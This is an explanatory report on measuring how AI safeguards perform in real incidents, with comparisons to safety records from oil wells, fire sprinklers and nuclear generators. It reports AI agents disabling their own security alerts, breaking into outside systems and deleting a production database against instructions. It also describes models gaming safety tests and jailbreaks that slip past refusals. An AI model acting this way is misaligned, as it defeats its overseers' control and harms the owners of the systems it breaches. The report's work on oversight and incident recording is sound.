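# How AI safety safeguards have performed in real incidents, and how to keep the record

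## What a safeguard's performance record is

AI safeguards are the measures that developers build into and around an AI system to prevent, detect, stop or limit harm. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent and the barrier that keeps a coding program off the open internet. A hospital that wants to buy such a system, a regulator that supervises it and the safety lead at the firm that built it all want to know whether each safeguard has worked when people needed it. Developers mostly respond with test scores from before release. A performance record covers real use. It lists the occasions that called for the safeguard and what the safeguard did on each, and it counts successes as well as failures. Engineers keep such records for some industrial equipment, such as the blowout preventers that seal an oil well when the pressure surges, but few exist for AI safeguards.

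### The terms

The vocabulary comes mostly from safety engineering, and a house with a stove and a river nearby is enough to illustrate it.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | A measure meant to prevent, detect, stop or limit harm (here, harm from an AI system) | A smoke alarm |
| Layer | One safeguard among several that act on the same hazard in turn | The alarm, then the fire blanket, then the fire door |
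| Demand | An occasion in real use that calls for a safeguard, whether or not it works | A pan of oil catches fire (pressing the alarm's test button does not count) |
| Service record | The successes and failures of a safeguard on real demands | The alarm sounded in three of the building's four fires |
| Design basis | The hazards, and their severity, that a safeguard's builders meant it to withstand | A flood board for the front door, good for half a metre of water |
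| Exceedance | A demand more severe than the design basis | Eighty centimetres of water at that door |
| Denominator | The number of demands, or the amount of use, by which one divides the failures to get a rate | The four fires, of which the alarm missed one |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The oil smokes, the alarm stays silent, and somebody happens to walk in |

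A safeguard's success rate means little unless its author says what counts as one demand on the safeguard, because the same results can produce very different rates. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure for prompt injection, an attack that feeds a model inputs written to get round its safeguards. (The work is a late-2025 supplement to the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research to which over 100 experts contribute.) Sophisticated attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same chance of success and none influenced the next, that comes to roughly 7 percent per try. A developer could therefore correctly report that the safeguard stopped about 93 percent of attacks by counting tries, or about 50 percent by counting attackers.

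Near misses pose a different problem because many official definitions of an incident exclude them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in force. The OECD and the EU's AI Act require that harm has happened. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a nonprofit, also includes "near harm" events, and California's law SB 53 covers at least one kind of event before any harm occurs, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI. A register limited to harms omits both the near misses in which the last safeguard held and those in which every safeguard failed and only luck prevented harm.

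### The safeguards in use

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, catalogue the techniques and their weak points. The main safeguards that stand between a released system and harm are these:

- Refusal training happens before release. Developers construct attacks that draw harmful answers out of the model, then train it to decline. Users can still sometimes get through by rephrasing a request or cutting it into innocent-looking steps.
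- Filters on inputs and outputs are separate programs that read what goes into the model and what comes out, and block what breaks the rules. They need extra computing power, and some attacks get past them.
- Account monitoring looks for signs of misuse in what a user does with the system, and the developer bans the accounts it catches. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, slower and more thorough classifiers recheck the exchanges that the fast filters flagged, and other monitors go through stored logs from time to time.
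- Sandboxes and network limits confine an agent (a model that takes actions on its own) to a closed environment, for instance by denying it the right to post to the internet or edit a computer's files. They do not suit a job that the agent can only do out in the world.
- Permission prompts hold an agent until the user confirms its plan.
- Action monitors watch what an agent does, and often the reasoning it writes down beforehand, and flag suspicious steps. A developer who trains a model on such a monitor's verdicts may teach it to hide its reasoning. An agent can also simply switch the alarm off: one inside OpenAI disabled security alerts because it took a user's order to send no Slack messages to cover them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).
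- Automatic shutdown halts the system once a monitor registers a set danger sign, without waiting for anyone to decide.
- Human review puts a person in charge of flagged cases or high-stakes decisions. People are often too slow for the job, and they tend to trust the machine more than it deserves. They also notice things: in a study of generative-AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.
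- Restricted access reserves a system, or its most dangerous abilities, for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

Developers stack these measures, a strategy they call defence in depth. If two layers each miss one attack in ten and fail for unrelated reasons, together they miss one in a hundred. If the same attacks get past both, the pair still misses one in ten and the second layer adds nothing. Layers may not fail independently. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks built to break each layer in turn got through several of them. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, a United Nations scientific panel found that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed together when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A performance record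 needs an entry for each layer, because a single entry per incident would not show which layers failed together.

A safeguard's performance record also needs to name the hazard. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database by how the harm came about. Hoffmann points out that security measures can reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about a system that works as intended and still does damage where it is deployed. An excellent record of blocking bomb-making questions therefore doesn't show whether a filter prevents that kind of damage.

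### Why a test score is not a service record

Testers choose which hazards to test. In a post of 3 December 2026 on how it measures whether its models behave as intended, OpenAI said that repeated tests cover only known risks and a selection of environments, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. Real users go outside that selection without trying. Researchers cited by Bengio and colleagues got past a model's refusals just by putting harmful requests into the past tense. In medicine, another study followed models with strong benchmark scores through more than 300,000 real interactions and still found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

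The system in use may also differ from the one that was tested. Businesses that license a model often adjust it, and the adjustment can look harmless. In one experiment in the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, language models were trained further to sound warm and empathetic. Their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors that included unsafe medical advice and support for conspiracy theories. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so anyone relying on the benchmarks would have missed the change. Developers also alter the safeguards themselves, and a score from before such a change describes a different safeguard. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6.2 models (its published account of their testing), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the company adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after it saw their resistance to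 jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) get worse.

Knowing that a test is under way can change how people and models behave. Staff who expect a drill answer the alarm faster. Models can also recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study for OpenAI, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. The test checked whether an agent respects warnings that it meets during a task, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae, although the usual fear is that models behave better in tests than in real use. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were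 being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real cases.

Awareness of being tested does not seem to explain the gap by itself. Models succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs in which they worked out the test's true purpose, but in only 22.8 percent of runs in which they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because a model wary of planted text will treat a genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen tested this explanation by varying what they told the agent. Performance did not change significantly when they told it only that it was under evaluation, but success rates rose substantially when they told it the right objective and fell substantially when they told it the wrong one. The test cases match real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample, but the experiment provides causal evidence for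 the explanation.

Some tests may instead make models look better than they are, so marking every score up a little would not reliably correct for all this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts it to cheat. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor barely reacted (57 percent against 53). The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial setting, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, if tests can err in either direction, each one needs its own comparison with real use. This need is growing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went in a few months from almost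 no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones.

Finally, attackers read the results and adapt, so a score describes only the attacks in use when it was measured. Developers can train a model only against attacks they already have examples of, and each round of training sends attackers looking for new ones. One crowd-sourced effort that Bengio and colleagues describe gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The UN panel raises the possibility that agents themselves will also adapt. It left open whether present safeguards will work "once agents can understand them and plan around them", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

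Tests are still needed because a tester knows how many attacks were launched, a number that real use almost never provides. The security firm Gray Swan, for example, ran 15 different hidden-instruction attacks and put the chance of compromise at 94.3 percent for an Nvidia model and 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which cites TechCrunch. The two figures are comparable because both models faced the same kind of test. The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,200 incidents, but Hoffmann warns that their mix reflects what journalists find worth covering, so it does not show how common each kind is. It also can't be used to calculate how often safeguards fail, because no one recorded the times they worked.

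Tests can also cover hazards that rarely occur in practice. Gray Swan, for example, tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, where nobody should want to wait for enough real attempts to calculate a failure rate. In some tests, an auditor searches for failures with all the computing power available. These tests find failures that fixed tests miss, but their results depend on the auditor's access and resources, and according to РБК-Украина, OpenAI acknowledges that they do not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

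### How uncertain real-world effectiveness is

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing the field has to an agreed reading of the evidence. Its November 2025 update, by Bengio and colleagues, concludes that the overall effectiveness of current measures "remains uncertain", partly because the field lacks shared metrics for how safeguards perform in the real world over time. Models also change so fast that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them. An OECD analysis of 20 organisations, cited in the update, found that few systematically check whether the controls they document correspond to real outcomes. Other studies found that even leading developers often lack any system for connecting actual incidents to their safety documentation.

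In the full report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues also name the limited evidence on how safeguards perform across diverse real uses as a key challenge for policymakers. They add that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Missing incident reports make it hard to tell how much current practices reduce risk. In their table of safeguards, they call content filters "very effective" against accidents and misuse, and sandboxing an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do. The table gives no failure rate for either, so a buyer could not use it to choose between two products.

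That judgement is about missing evidence and does not show that safeguards fail. It is also dated, because the report draws on material from before December 2025. It leaves out the agent incidents of 2026, some of which have detailed public accounts of what each safeguard did.

A performance record has to be built from those accounts in order. The first step is to list the cases and note how each became public, because developers' disclosures and newspaper stories reveal different failures. The second is to record what every layer did in each case, including the layers that held. The third is to count the results, which requires a denominator or at least an honest estimate of one. Comparisons between developers or model generations come last, because without the earlier steps a firm that reports everything will look worse than a firm that reports nothing.

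## How engineers judge safety equipment by what happened in emergencies

AI developers can borrow methods from three industries that have kept performance records for decades. Records of blowout preventers on oil wells show how much the result depends on what counts as a failure. Fire-sprinkler statisticians split "did it work?" into two questions. Nuclear engineers compare failures in scheduled tests with failures in real emergencies.

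### Blowout preventers

A blowout preventer is a tall stack of seals and steel rams on top of an oil well. If oil or gas pushes into the well unexpectedly, which drillers call a kick, the crew closes rubber seals around the drill pipe. As a last resort, two steel blades known as a blind shear ram cut through the pipe and close the hole. An uncontrolled kick becomes a blowout. On 20 April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and the preventer failed to seal the well. Less than six weeks earlier, the risk consultancy DNV had completed a study for an oil company that put the reliability of such preventers at about 99 percent. Midé Technology Corporation's *Deep Water Drilling Risk Reduction Assessment* (2010), commissioned by the US offshore regulator, re-examined DNV's analysis.

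Midé began with 573 blowout events in the database of SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. Restricting them to four drilling regions, the years 1980 to 2007 and certain kinds of well work left 101, of which 23 happened in more than 100 metres of water. In 12 of those 23, the flow came from a deep zone rather than a shallow one, and in 10 of the 12, some of it escaped at the surface. DNV had applied similar filters and ended with 11 cases. By its count, the blowout preventer controlled the well in six of them and failed in five.

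That is a 55 percent success rate, from the same study that reported 99 percent. DNV got the higher figure from a fault tree, a diagram that shows which faults could cause a failure and combines their probabilities. Many of those probabilities depend on how long a fault goes unnoticed. For example, a ram fails to close about once in 16,193 days, and crews test it every 14 days. A fault arises on average halfway between two tests, so the ram is broken and undetected for about 7 days in every 16,193, or 0.043 percent of the time. Adding up the faults in valves, hydraulic lines and controls gives a failure probability of about 1 percent for a preventer with one blind shear ram and 0.68 percent for one with two. Midé rebuilt the trees and confirmed these results, though it could not trace some of the inputs.

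The 99 percent is therefore roughly the chance that the hardware is in working order at a random moment, and does not allow for what a blowout does to the equipment. The thick joints between lengths of drill pipe make up 5 to 8 percent of the pipe, and an ordinary shear ram can hardly cut them. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), DNV apparently left these joints out. The same report describes tests from 2002 in which five of seven preventers cut the pipe in a workshop, but only three of six did once the testers allowed for the pressure at working depth. On the Deepwater Horizon, the pipe had moved to one side, where the blades could not cut it and then seal the well.

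The 55 percent figure has the opposite weakness. It covers only wells that had already blown out, so it leaves out every kick that a preventer stopped early.

Even for those wells, the figure depends on how one reads each case. Midé listed its ten cases in a table, marked five of them as preventer failures, and wrote that in the other five the preventer had closed and secured the well. Its own descriptions support that for only one of the five. An appendix reprints DNV's notes on the five failures in DNV's count, which allows a comparison:

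| Date | What happened | Midé's verdict | Among DNV's five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1984 | The shear ram lacked the power to cut the pipe, and the acoustic backup failed too | Failed | Yes |
| September 1984 | An explosion cut the hydraulic lines, so the crew could not close the shear ram | Failed | Yes |
| January 1985 | The crew finally closed the well with the preventer | Not failed | Yes |
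| May 1988 | Someone had removed the preventer | Not failed | No |
| November 1989 | The well began to flow two hours after cementing, and the crew diverted the flow | Not failed | No |
| January 1996 | The rams closed but the flow did not change | Failed | No |
| November 1997 | The preventer closed, but gas had already risen into the equipment above | Failed | No |
| February 1999 | Nobody used the preventer | Not failed | No |
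| February 2000 | A worker hit the disconnect button by accident, and the upper section came away | Failed (with a question mark) | Yes |
| September 2002 | Nobody used the preventer | Not failed | Yes |

Both firms counted five failures, but they agree on only three of the cases. The January 1985 well shows how they can disagree. According to DNV's notes, the seals closed, but then an air line broke, the system lost pressure, and the seals reopened and let the well flow. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether one judges the first attempt or the last. For September 2002, DNV blamed poor cement, and the appendix's heading refers to failed "safety systems" in general, so DNV may not have meant that the preventer failed. Three cases are on neither firm's list of failures, and none of them is described as a case where the preventer closed the well.

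Four reasonable rules, applied to the same ten descriptions, give these results:

| Counting rule | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every case not marked "failed" is a success | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Count only cases where the crew used the preventer or tried to; success means that the rams or seals closed | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Count the same six cases; success means that the preventer stopped the flow | 1 of 6 | 17% |
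| Count all ten; an absent or unused preventer gave no protection | 1 of 10 | 10% |

The first two rules give the same total only by coincidence, since they count different wells as successes. A manufacturer might reasonably prefer to leave out the well from which someone had removed the preventer, while people living on the coast would want to count it. DNV may have had fuller case files that justify its six successes, which is why Midé adopted its numbers. But readers can't check those successes because they appear only as a total.

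The choice of denominator matters at least as much. Midé also lists 25 releases in deep water that crews brought under control, which the count above leaves out. In 14 of them, the crew activated a secondary barrier after a limited escape. If that barrier was always the preventer, and if all 14 belong in the comparison, DNV's 6 successes in 11 become 20 in 25, or 80 percent. Midé's list also omits kicks that crews stopped before anything escaped. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council report that SINTEF found 48 kicks in 83 deepwater wells drilled in 1997 and 1998. By a rough extrapolation from that rate, the 5,611 deeper wells in DNV's study would have had more than 3,000 kicks, and five failures would be fewer than two per thousand kicks. But most kicks are much milder than a blowout, so a rate per kick mostly measures how the seals handle routine trouble, not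 how the preventer performs in the extreme conditions that a rate per blowout covers.

Midé used the wrong number of wells when it checked its own model against real failures. It thought some of DNV's assumptions were too optimistic, such as a 90 percent chance that a robot submarine could trigger a stuck preventer, and lowered them. For a preventer with one shear ram and a robot submarine as backup, its revised model predicted one uncontrolled blowout per 3,265 wells, compared with one per 8,534 on DNV's assumptions. Midé then divided the 15,800 wells in the study by the five failures and got one per 3,160, which seemed to match its prediction closely. But all five failures happened in more than 100 metres of water, and the 15,800 wells include shallower ones. Dividing the 5,611 deeper wells by five gives one per 1,122, so uncontrolled blowouts were about three times as frequent as the revised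 model predicted.

### Fire sprinklers

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American standards body, measures how often sprinklers operate in fires large enough to set them off, and how often those that operate are effective in controlling the fire. For 2015 to 2019, the rates were 92 percent and 96 percent respectively, according to NFPA Journal (2022). Multiplying them gives a chance of about 88 percent that a system both operates and is effective.

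The newest edition of NFPA's *U.S. Experience with Sprinklers* covers 2017 to 2021. According to NFPA Journal (2024), it shows that home sprinklers operated in most fires large enough to activate them. VdS, a German certification body, quotes NFPA figures of 92 percent for operation and 97 percent for effectiveness when sprinklers operate, or 89 percent combined. These rates have changed little in two decades. Rohr and Hall (2005), in *U.S. Experience with Sprinklers and Other Fire Extinguishing Equipment*, found that 7 percent of systems failed to operate. Later NFPA reports put the share at 9 percent for 2005 to 2009 (*U.S. Experience with Sprinklers*) and 8 percent for 2010 to 2014 (NFPA, 2017).

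Separating whether a sprinkler system started from whether it controlled the fire also helps with repairs. A system that never starts may only need somebody to open a valve, while one that starts but fails to control the fire may need more water or a different layout. Rohr and Hall attributed nearly all failures to operate to shut-offs and other human errors. In NFPA Journal (2012), the most common reason was that someone had shut the system off before the fire began, which a laboratory test of the sprinkler head would not have revealed.

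NFPA counts a system that someone has switched off as a failure. The *Optimal Sprinkler Report* (2019), a British analysis, does not. It looked at 879 fires in which a sprinkler system did not operate and fire services had recorded why:

- In 370 of the fires, the system did not cover the area that was burning.
- In 115 the fire was too small to set the system off.
- In 18 someone had turned the system off.
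- In 13 the fire was out before the system could activate.
- In 57 the system should have worked and did not.

The report counts only the 57 as failures and puts reliability at 94 percent. Adding the 18 systems that someone had turned off would raise the number of failures by almost a third. The 370 fires in unprotected areas are harder to classify. They are not evidence of a sprinkler's quality, but they do mean that many people in buildings with sprinklers had no protection where the fire started. A good record can keep all of these categories, as long as it names them, and let readers choose which to count as failures.

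The American figures also exclude some fires. For 2005 to 2009, NFPA left out fires in buildings under construction, fires in properties with no sprinklers in the fire area, and small confined fires, which are almost never large enough to set off a working sprinkler. The estimates are based on fires reported to a fire department, so if a sprinkler put out a fire and nobody called for help, it would not be counted as a success.

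Applying the same rule to every system allows a fair comparison between designs. Wet-pipe sprinkler systems keep water in the pipes at all times, while dry-pipe systems hold air until a sprinkler opens. In NFPA Journal's 2012 figures, wet-pipe systems operated effectively in 89 percent of fires and dry-pipe systems in 76 percent. The average of 88 percent mostly reflects wet-pipe systems, which are far more common, so it would mislead someone installing a dry-pipe system.

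### Emergency diesel generators

A nuclear reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down. If the grid fails, diesel generators at the plant have to start and take over. They are rarely needed, so operators test them frequently, and engineers have long worried that the tests might not predict how the generators will perform in an emergency.

In *Emergency Diesel Generator Power System Reliability 1987–1993*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Grant, Poloski and colleagues (1996) examined 181 unplanned demands, when a plant actually needed its generator, and 682 of the long tests that plants run every 18 months. They found 50 failures in total. From these data they estimated a 4.4 percent chance that a generator would fail to deliver power for eight hours, or 6.9 percent if failures that staff fixed during the emergency are counted. About 70 percent of the unreliability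 came from generators that were under maintenance when the plant needed them. Scheduled tests don't reveal this problem because plants don't schedule them while a generator is out for maintenance.

Whether plants met their official reliability targets depended on whether time out of service for maintenance was counted. Grant and colleagues compared 19 plants against a target of 97.5 percent reliability and found that 18 met it when maintenance was ignored, but none did when it was included. The regulation behind the targets was based on the assumption that a generator would be out of service for maintenance 0.7 percent of the time, but the actual figure in the data was 3 percent.

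Real emergencies and long tests also revealed different faults. In emergencies, faulty temperature and pressure switches sometimes triggered a generator's automatic shutdown, and staff never found the cause of about half of these failures. The long tests revealed blown fuses, leaks and loose parts. Many of the leaks and loose parts appeared only after the engine had run for over an hour, so the shorter monthly tests could miss them. The length of the emergency also matters. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, a US National Renewable Energy Laboratory study of ordinary backup generators, estimates that a single well-maintained machine has only an 80 percent chance of lasting through a two-week power cut.

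*Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) gives more recent figures for 234 generators in the emergency power systems of American nuclear plants. The laboratory calculated the industry-average rates below separately, so readers cannot derive them from the failure counts alone.

| Kind of failure | Failures, 2013–2022 | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to start | 84 | 0.22% of demands (about 1 in 450) |
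| Starts, but fails to take the load or run for the first hour | 95 | 0.33% of demands (about 1 in 300) |
| Fails after the first hour | 111 | 0.12% per hour (about once in 850 hours) |

At these rates, a generator has about a 1.4 percent chance of failing during an eight-hour emergency. It is also out of service for testing and maintenance 1.5 percent of the time, which brings the total chance that it is unavailable or fails to about 2.9 percent.

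Over 95 percent of the demands behind such data are tests. Ma therefore counted only the failures from unplanned demands, and for all three kinds of failure the number fell within the range that the industry-wide estimates predict. The check is not strong, because real demands are few and a small sample is compatible with a wide range of failure rates, but it gives engineers some reason to trust the tests. Engineers also keep repeating the check. *Detailed Study of Emergency Diesel Generator Performance Using EPIX/RADS Database* made a similar comparison for 1998 to 2007, and Ma (2025), in *System Study*, extends the laboratory's emergency power series to 2024.

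Real data can also show that a model underestimates reliability. Grant and colleagues found that the plants' own risk assessments put the chance of a generator stopping during a 24-hour emergency about 30 times higher than the operating record did. DNV's fault trees overestimated reliability, so no standard correction can convert a calculated reliability into a real one.

### What carries over to AI

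Records for AI safeguards can be kept in almost the same way. Whoever compiles one should define a demand and a success before looking at the results, and should publish each case individually. Midé's conclusions were shaky, but it printed its ten rows, so anyone can recount them. The sprinkler and generator records show why "switched off" needs its own category. When an agent at OpenAI disabled its own security alerts, for instance, the alerts neither worked nor malfunctioned. Leaving out such a case would make the safeguard look more reliable than it was, as ignoring maintenance did for the generators.

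Sprinkler statistics also suggest two rates for scoring a monitor: how often it raises an alarm when it should, and how often the alarm leads to something that stops the harm. A correct alarm that nobody reads would count as a success only in the first rate. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon could confirm that a command had arrived, but according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, it had no sensor to show whether the rams had moved. Likewise, a log entry showing that a shutdown command was sent is weak evidence that the agent stopped.

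The generator studies show one way to check whether a test score can be trusted, which is to apply the same definition of failure to tests and real demands and compare the results. Hsu and Arnesen made an early comparison of this kind for AI, between a safety test and real coding work. Their two sets of results diverged, whereas those for the generators broadly agreed.

Pooling data over many years works for blowout preventers but transfers poorly to AI. The ram-type preventer dates from 1922, and the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council found that its design had changed little since. An analyst can therefore put blowouts from 1984 and 2002 in the same table, because they involved roughly the same machine. AI developers replace their models within months, so a record that pools several model generations may describe a product no longer sold, and a record for a single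 generation may hold too few serious cases to give a useful rate. Preventer data had a mild version of this problem too, because drillers moved to stronger and heavier pipe that was harder for the rams to cut.

Attackers also make it harder to predict a safeguard's performance from its record. Someone who finds a way past a chatbot's refusals can publish it the same afternoon, and it may then work on every copy of the model. By contrast, where a fire starts does not depend on which sprinklers are out of order, and a failure at one nuclear plant does not cause the grid to fail at the others. A buyer can therefore infer less about the tenth month from nine months of success than they could for a generator, unless the record also shows that the attacks stayed much the same.

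Who writes the record also matters. Fire departments report on sprinklers that they did not make or sell, and nuclear operators report generator failures to an industry database that the regulator's analysts can use. For AI, the developer usually holds the logs and decides what to publish. Those logs could be much better than a fire officer's form because they can capture every exchange, including the ones where a safeguard worked. Common hazards may produce enough demands in a few weeks to give a usable rate for one model generation. Rare and severe hazards will not, so their individual case descriptions matter more than the rate.

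## Where the cases come from and which ones are missing

Statistics on sprinkler performance start with fires reported to fire departments. There is no comparable set of reports for AI incidents, so anyone compiling a record has to gather cases from news archives, developers' own reports, court papers and researchers' write-ups. Each source over-represents a different kind of failure, and hardly any collect cases in which a safeguard worked.

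### The public databases

The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what belongs. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors seem to pass on stories they happen to read instead of searching for them, so the contents depend a good deal on what about a hundred people read. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that most of the leading contributors come from civil society.

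*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' current rules, dated 1 October 2026. An entry needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. The editors normally exclude failures confined to tests and attacks that have only been demonstrated.

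The database's rule on near harm matters most for a performance record. It counts a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the injury. An event belongs in the database if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The rule makes sense for an archive of harm, but it excludes the cases in which a built-in safeguard worked.

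When the editors cannot establish when a harm happened, they may use the date of a lawsuit or of the first news report, so readers could attribute the failure to a later model generation than the one responsible. Atherton and McGregor also warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

They expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and they ask researchers not to present its counts as safety rates. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) gives an idea of how much prominence matters. It compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. OpenAI, which doesn't file there, was linked to more incidents than any company that does, except Alphabet. Famous firms have more users and more reporters watching them, and the count can't separate these two effects. Trends are also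 hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an incident index for insurers, notes that public attention to AI increases the number of reports, while incidents that have become routine may get less coverage.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident). Language models sort clusters of news articles into the two categories. The monitor is better for finding cases than for counting them. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a follow-up story a week later can become a second incident, and it includes trend pieces that describe no single event. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after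 they removed trend pieces and duplicates.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, type of risk and severity. It adds no cases of its own, so it lacks whatever that database missed. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human reviewers on ten incidents. The reviewers agreed only modestly with each other about severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models matched that low level of agreement. On the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers' joint verdict less often than expected by chance. A rewritten prompt brought Claude Opus 4.6 up to the human level on all five sets of labels, but MIT had developed that prompt on the same ten incidents. MIT plans a larger study.

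*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers only agents and similar systems. Its 487 records describe events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026, and each has a source and a supporting quotation. The registry leaves out most jailbreaks that produce only text, so it contains little about chatbot refusals, and most of its sources don't mention what the safeguards did. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

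Databases that depend on news are especially likely to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a search for real cases of AI systems acting deceptively. A report can also take days to months to enter a database.

### Developers, courts and victims

A public database usually holds a short summary of each incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and the businesses that run AI systems can collect much fuller data on their own incidents, but that outsiders cannot analyse data kept inside the company. A developer's detailed published account is often the only place to learn which safeguard layers acted and in what order.

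Developers also publish threat reports, which describe the people they caught misusing their systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a company that invests more in detection will find more violations, and that its criteria may change over time. A rise in reported misuse could therefore mean more misuse or better monitoring. The reports also include harms that the developer prevented, which complicates an insurance index but helps a performance record, because no other source collects these successes. However, developers can only report the misuse they noticed, so threat reports can't be used to calculate what share of misuse their monitoring catches.

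System cards mostly describe tests, and few of them will supply a case where a safeguard was needed in real use. They are more useful for finding out which safeguards surrounded a model on the day of an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's risk assessments also draw on monitoring after release and, where applicable, on investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI can use incidents this way without publishing them.

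Lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents they would never release voluntarily, but they also discourage companies from writing such documents. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, blames this for the lack of corporate contributions after eight years in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). A claim for damages requires a harm, and a plaintiff's lawyers may obtain a company's internal catalogue of harms. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have in-house lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could well make products safer, but outsiders would know no more than before.

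Court papers have limits as evidence, too. A complaint gives one side's account, and if the company settles without admitting anything, the claims remain allegations. Court cases may also be rare when an agent breaks into someone else's computer. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that the main US computer-crime statute requires proof that the attacker gained access intentionally, and that it is unclear who the attacker is when an agent acted by itself.

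Victims can report an incident without the developer's permission, but they often depend on the developer to tell them it happened. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached the government's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

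### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe an incident's path into a public database as a series of six filters. They discuss the biases for the whole path, but the last column of this table lists each bias under the filter where it seems to matter most.

| Filter | What has to happen | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can see the harm | Slow, subtle or widely spread harm |
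| Attribution | Somebody recognises an AI failure | Harm that looks like human error or ordinary bureaucracy |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | Events in unregulated fields, where no institution keeps notes |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Events whose witnesses have something to lose, and victims without money or a public voice |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Stories outside the English-language press |
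| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Near misses, blocked attacks and laboratory demonstrations, depending on the database |

The losses from each filter multiply. If each of the six filters let half the cases through, only one in 64 would reach the database. This also distorts comparisons between kinds of failure. If two kinds are equally common but one is twice as likely to pass each filter, it will appear in the database 64 times as often as the other.

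One case that passed easily is from July 2025, when a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database during a change freeze and against repeated instructions. The loss was hard to overlook. The agent's role was clear because it had issued the commands itself during a task the user had given it, and a coding session normally leaves a written trail. The user had no AI product to protect and no obvious reason to keep quiet. The English-language press covered the story, and Wei and Heim include what appears to be the same event in their list of high-profile cases. Data loss is harm to property, so the case is within scope for both the AI Incident Database and the Agent Incident Registry.

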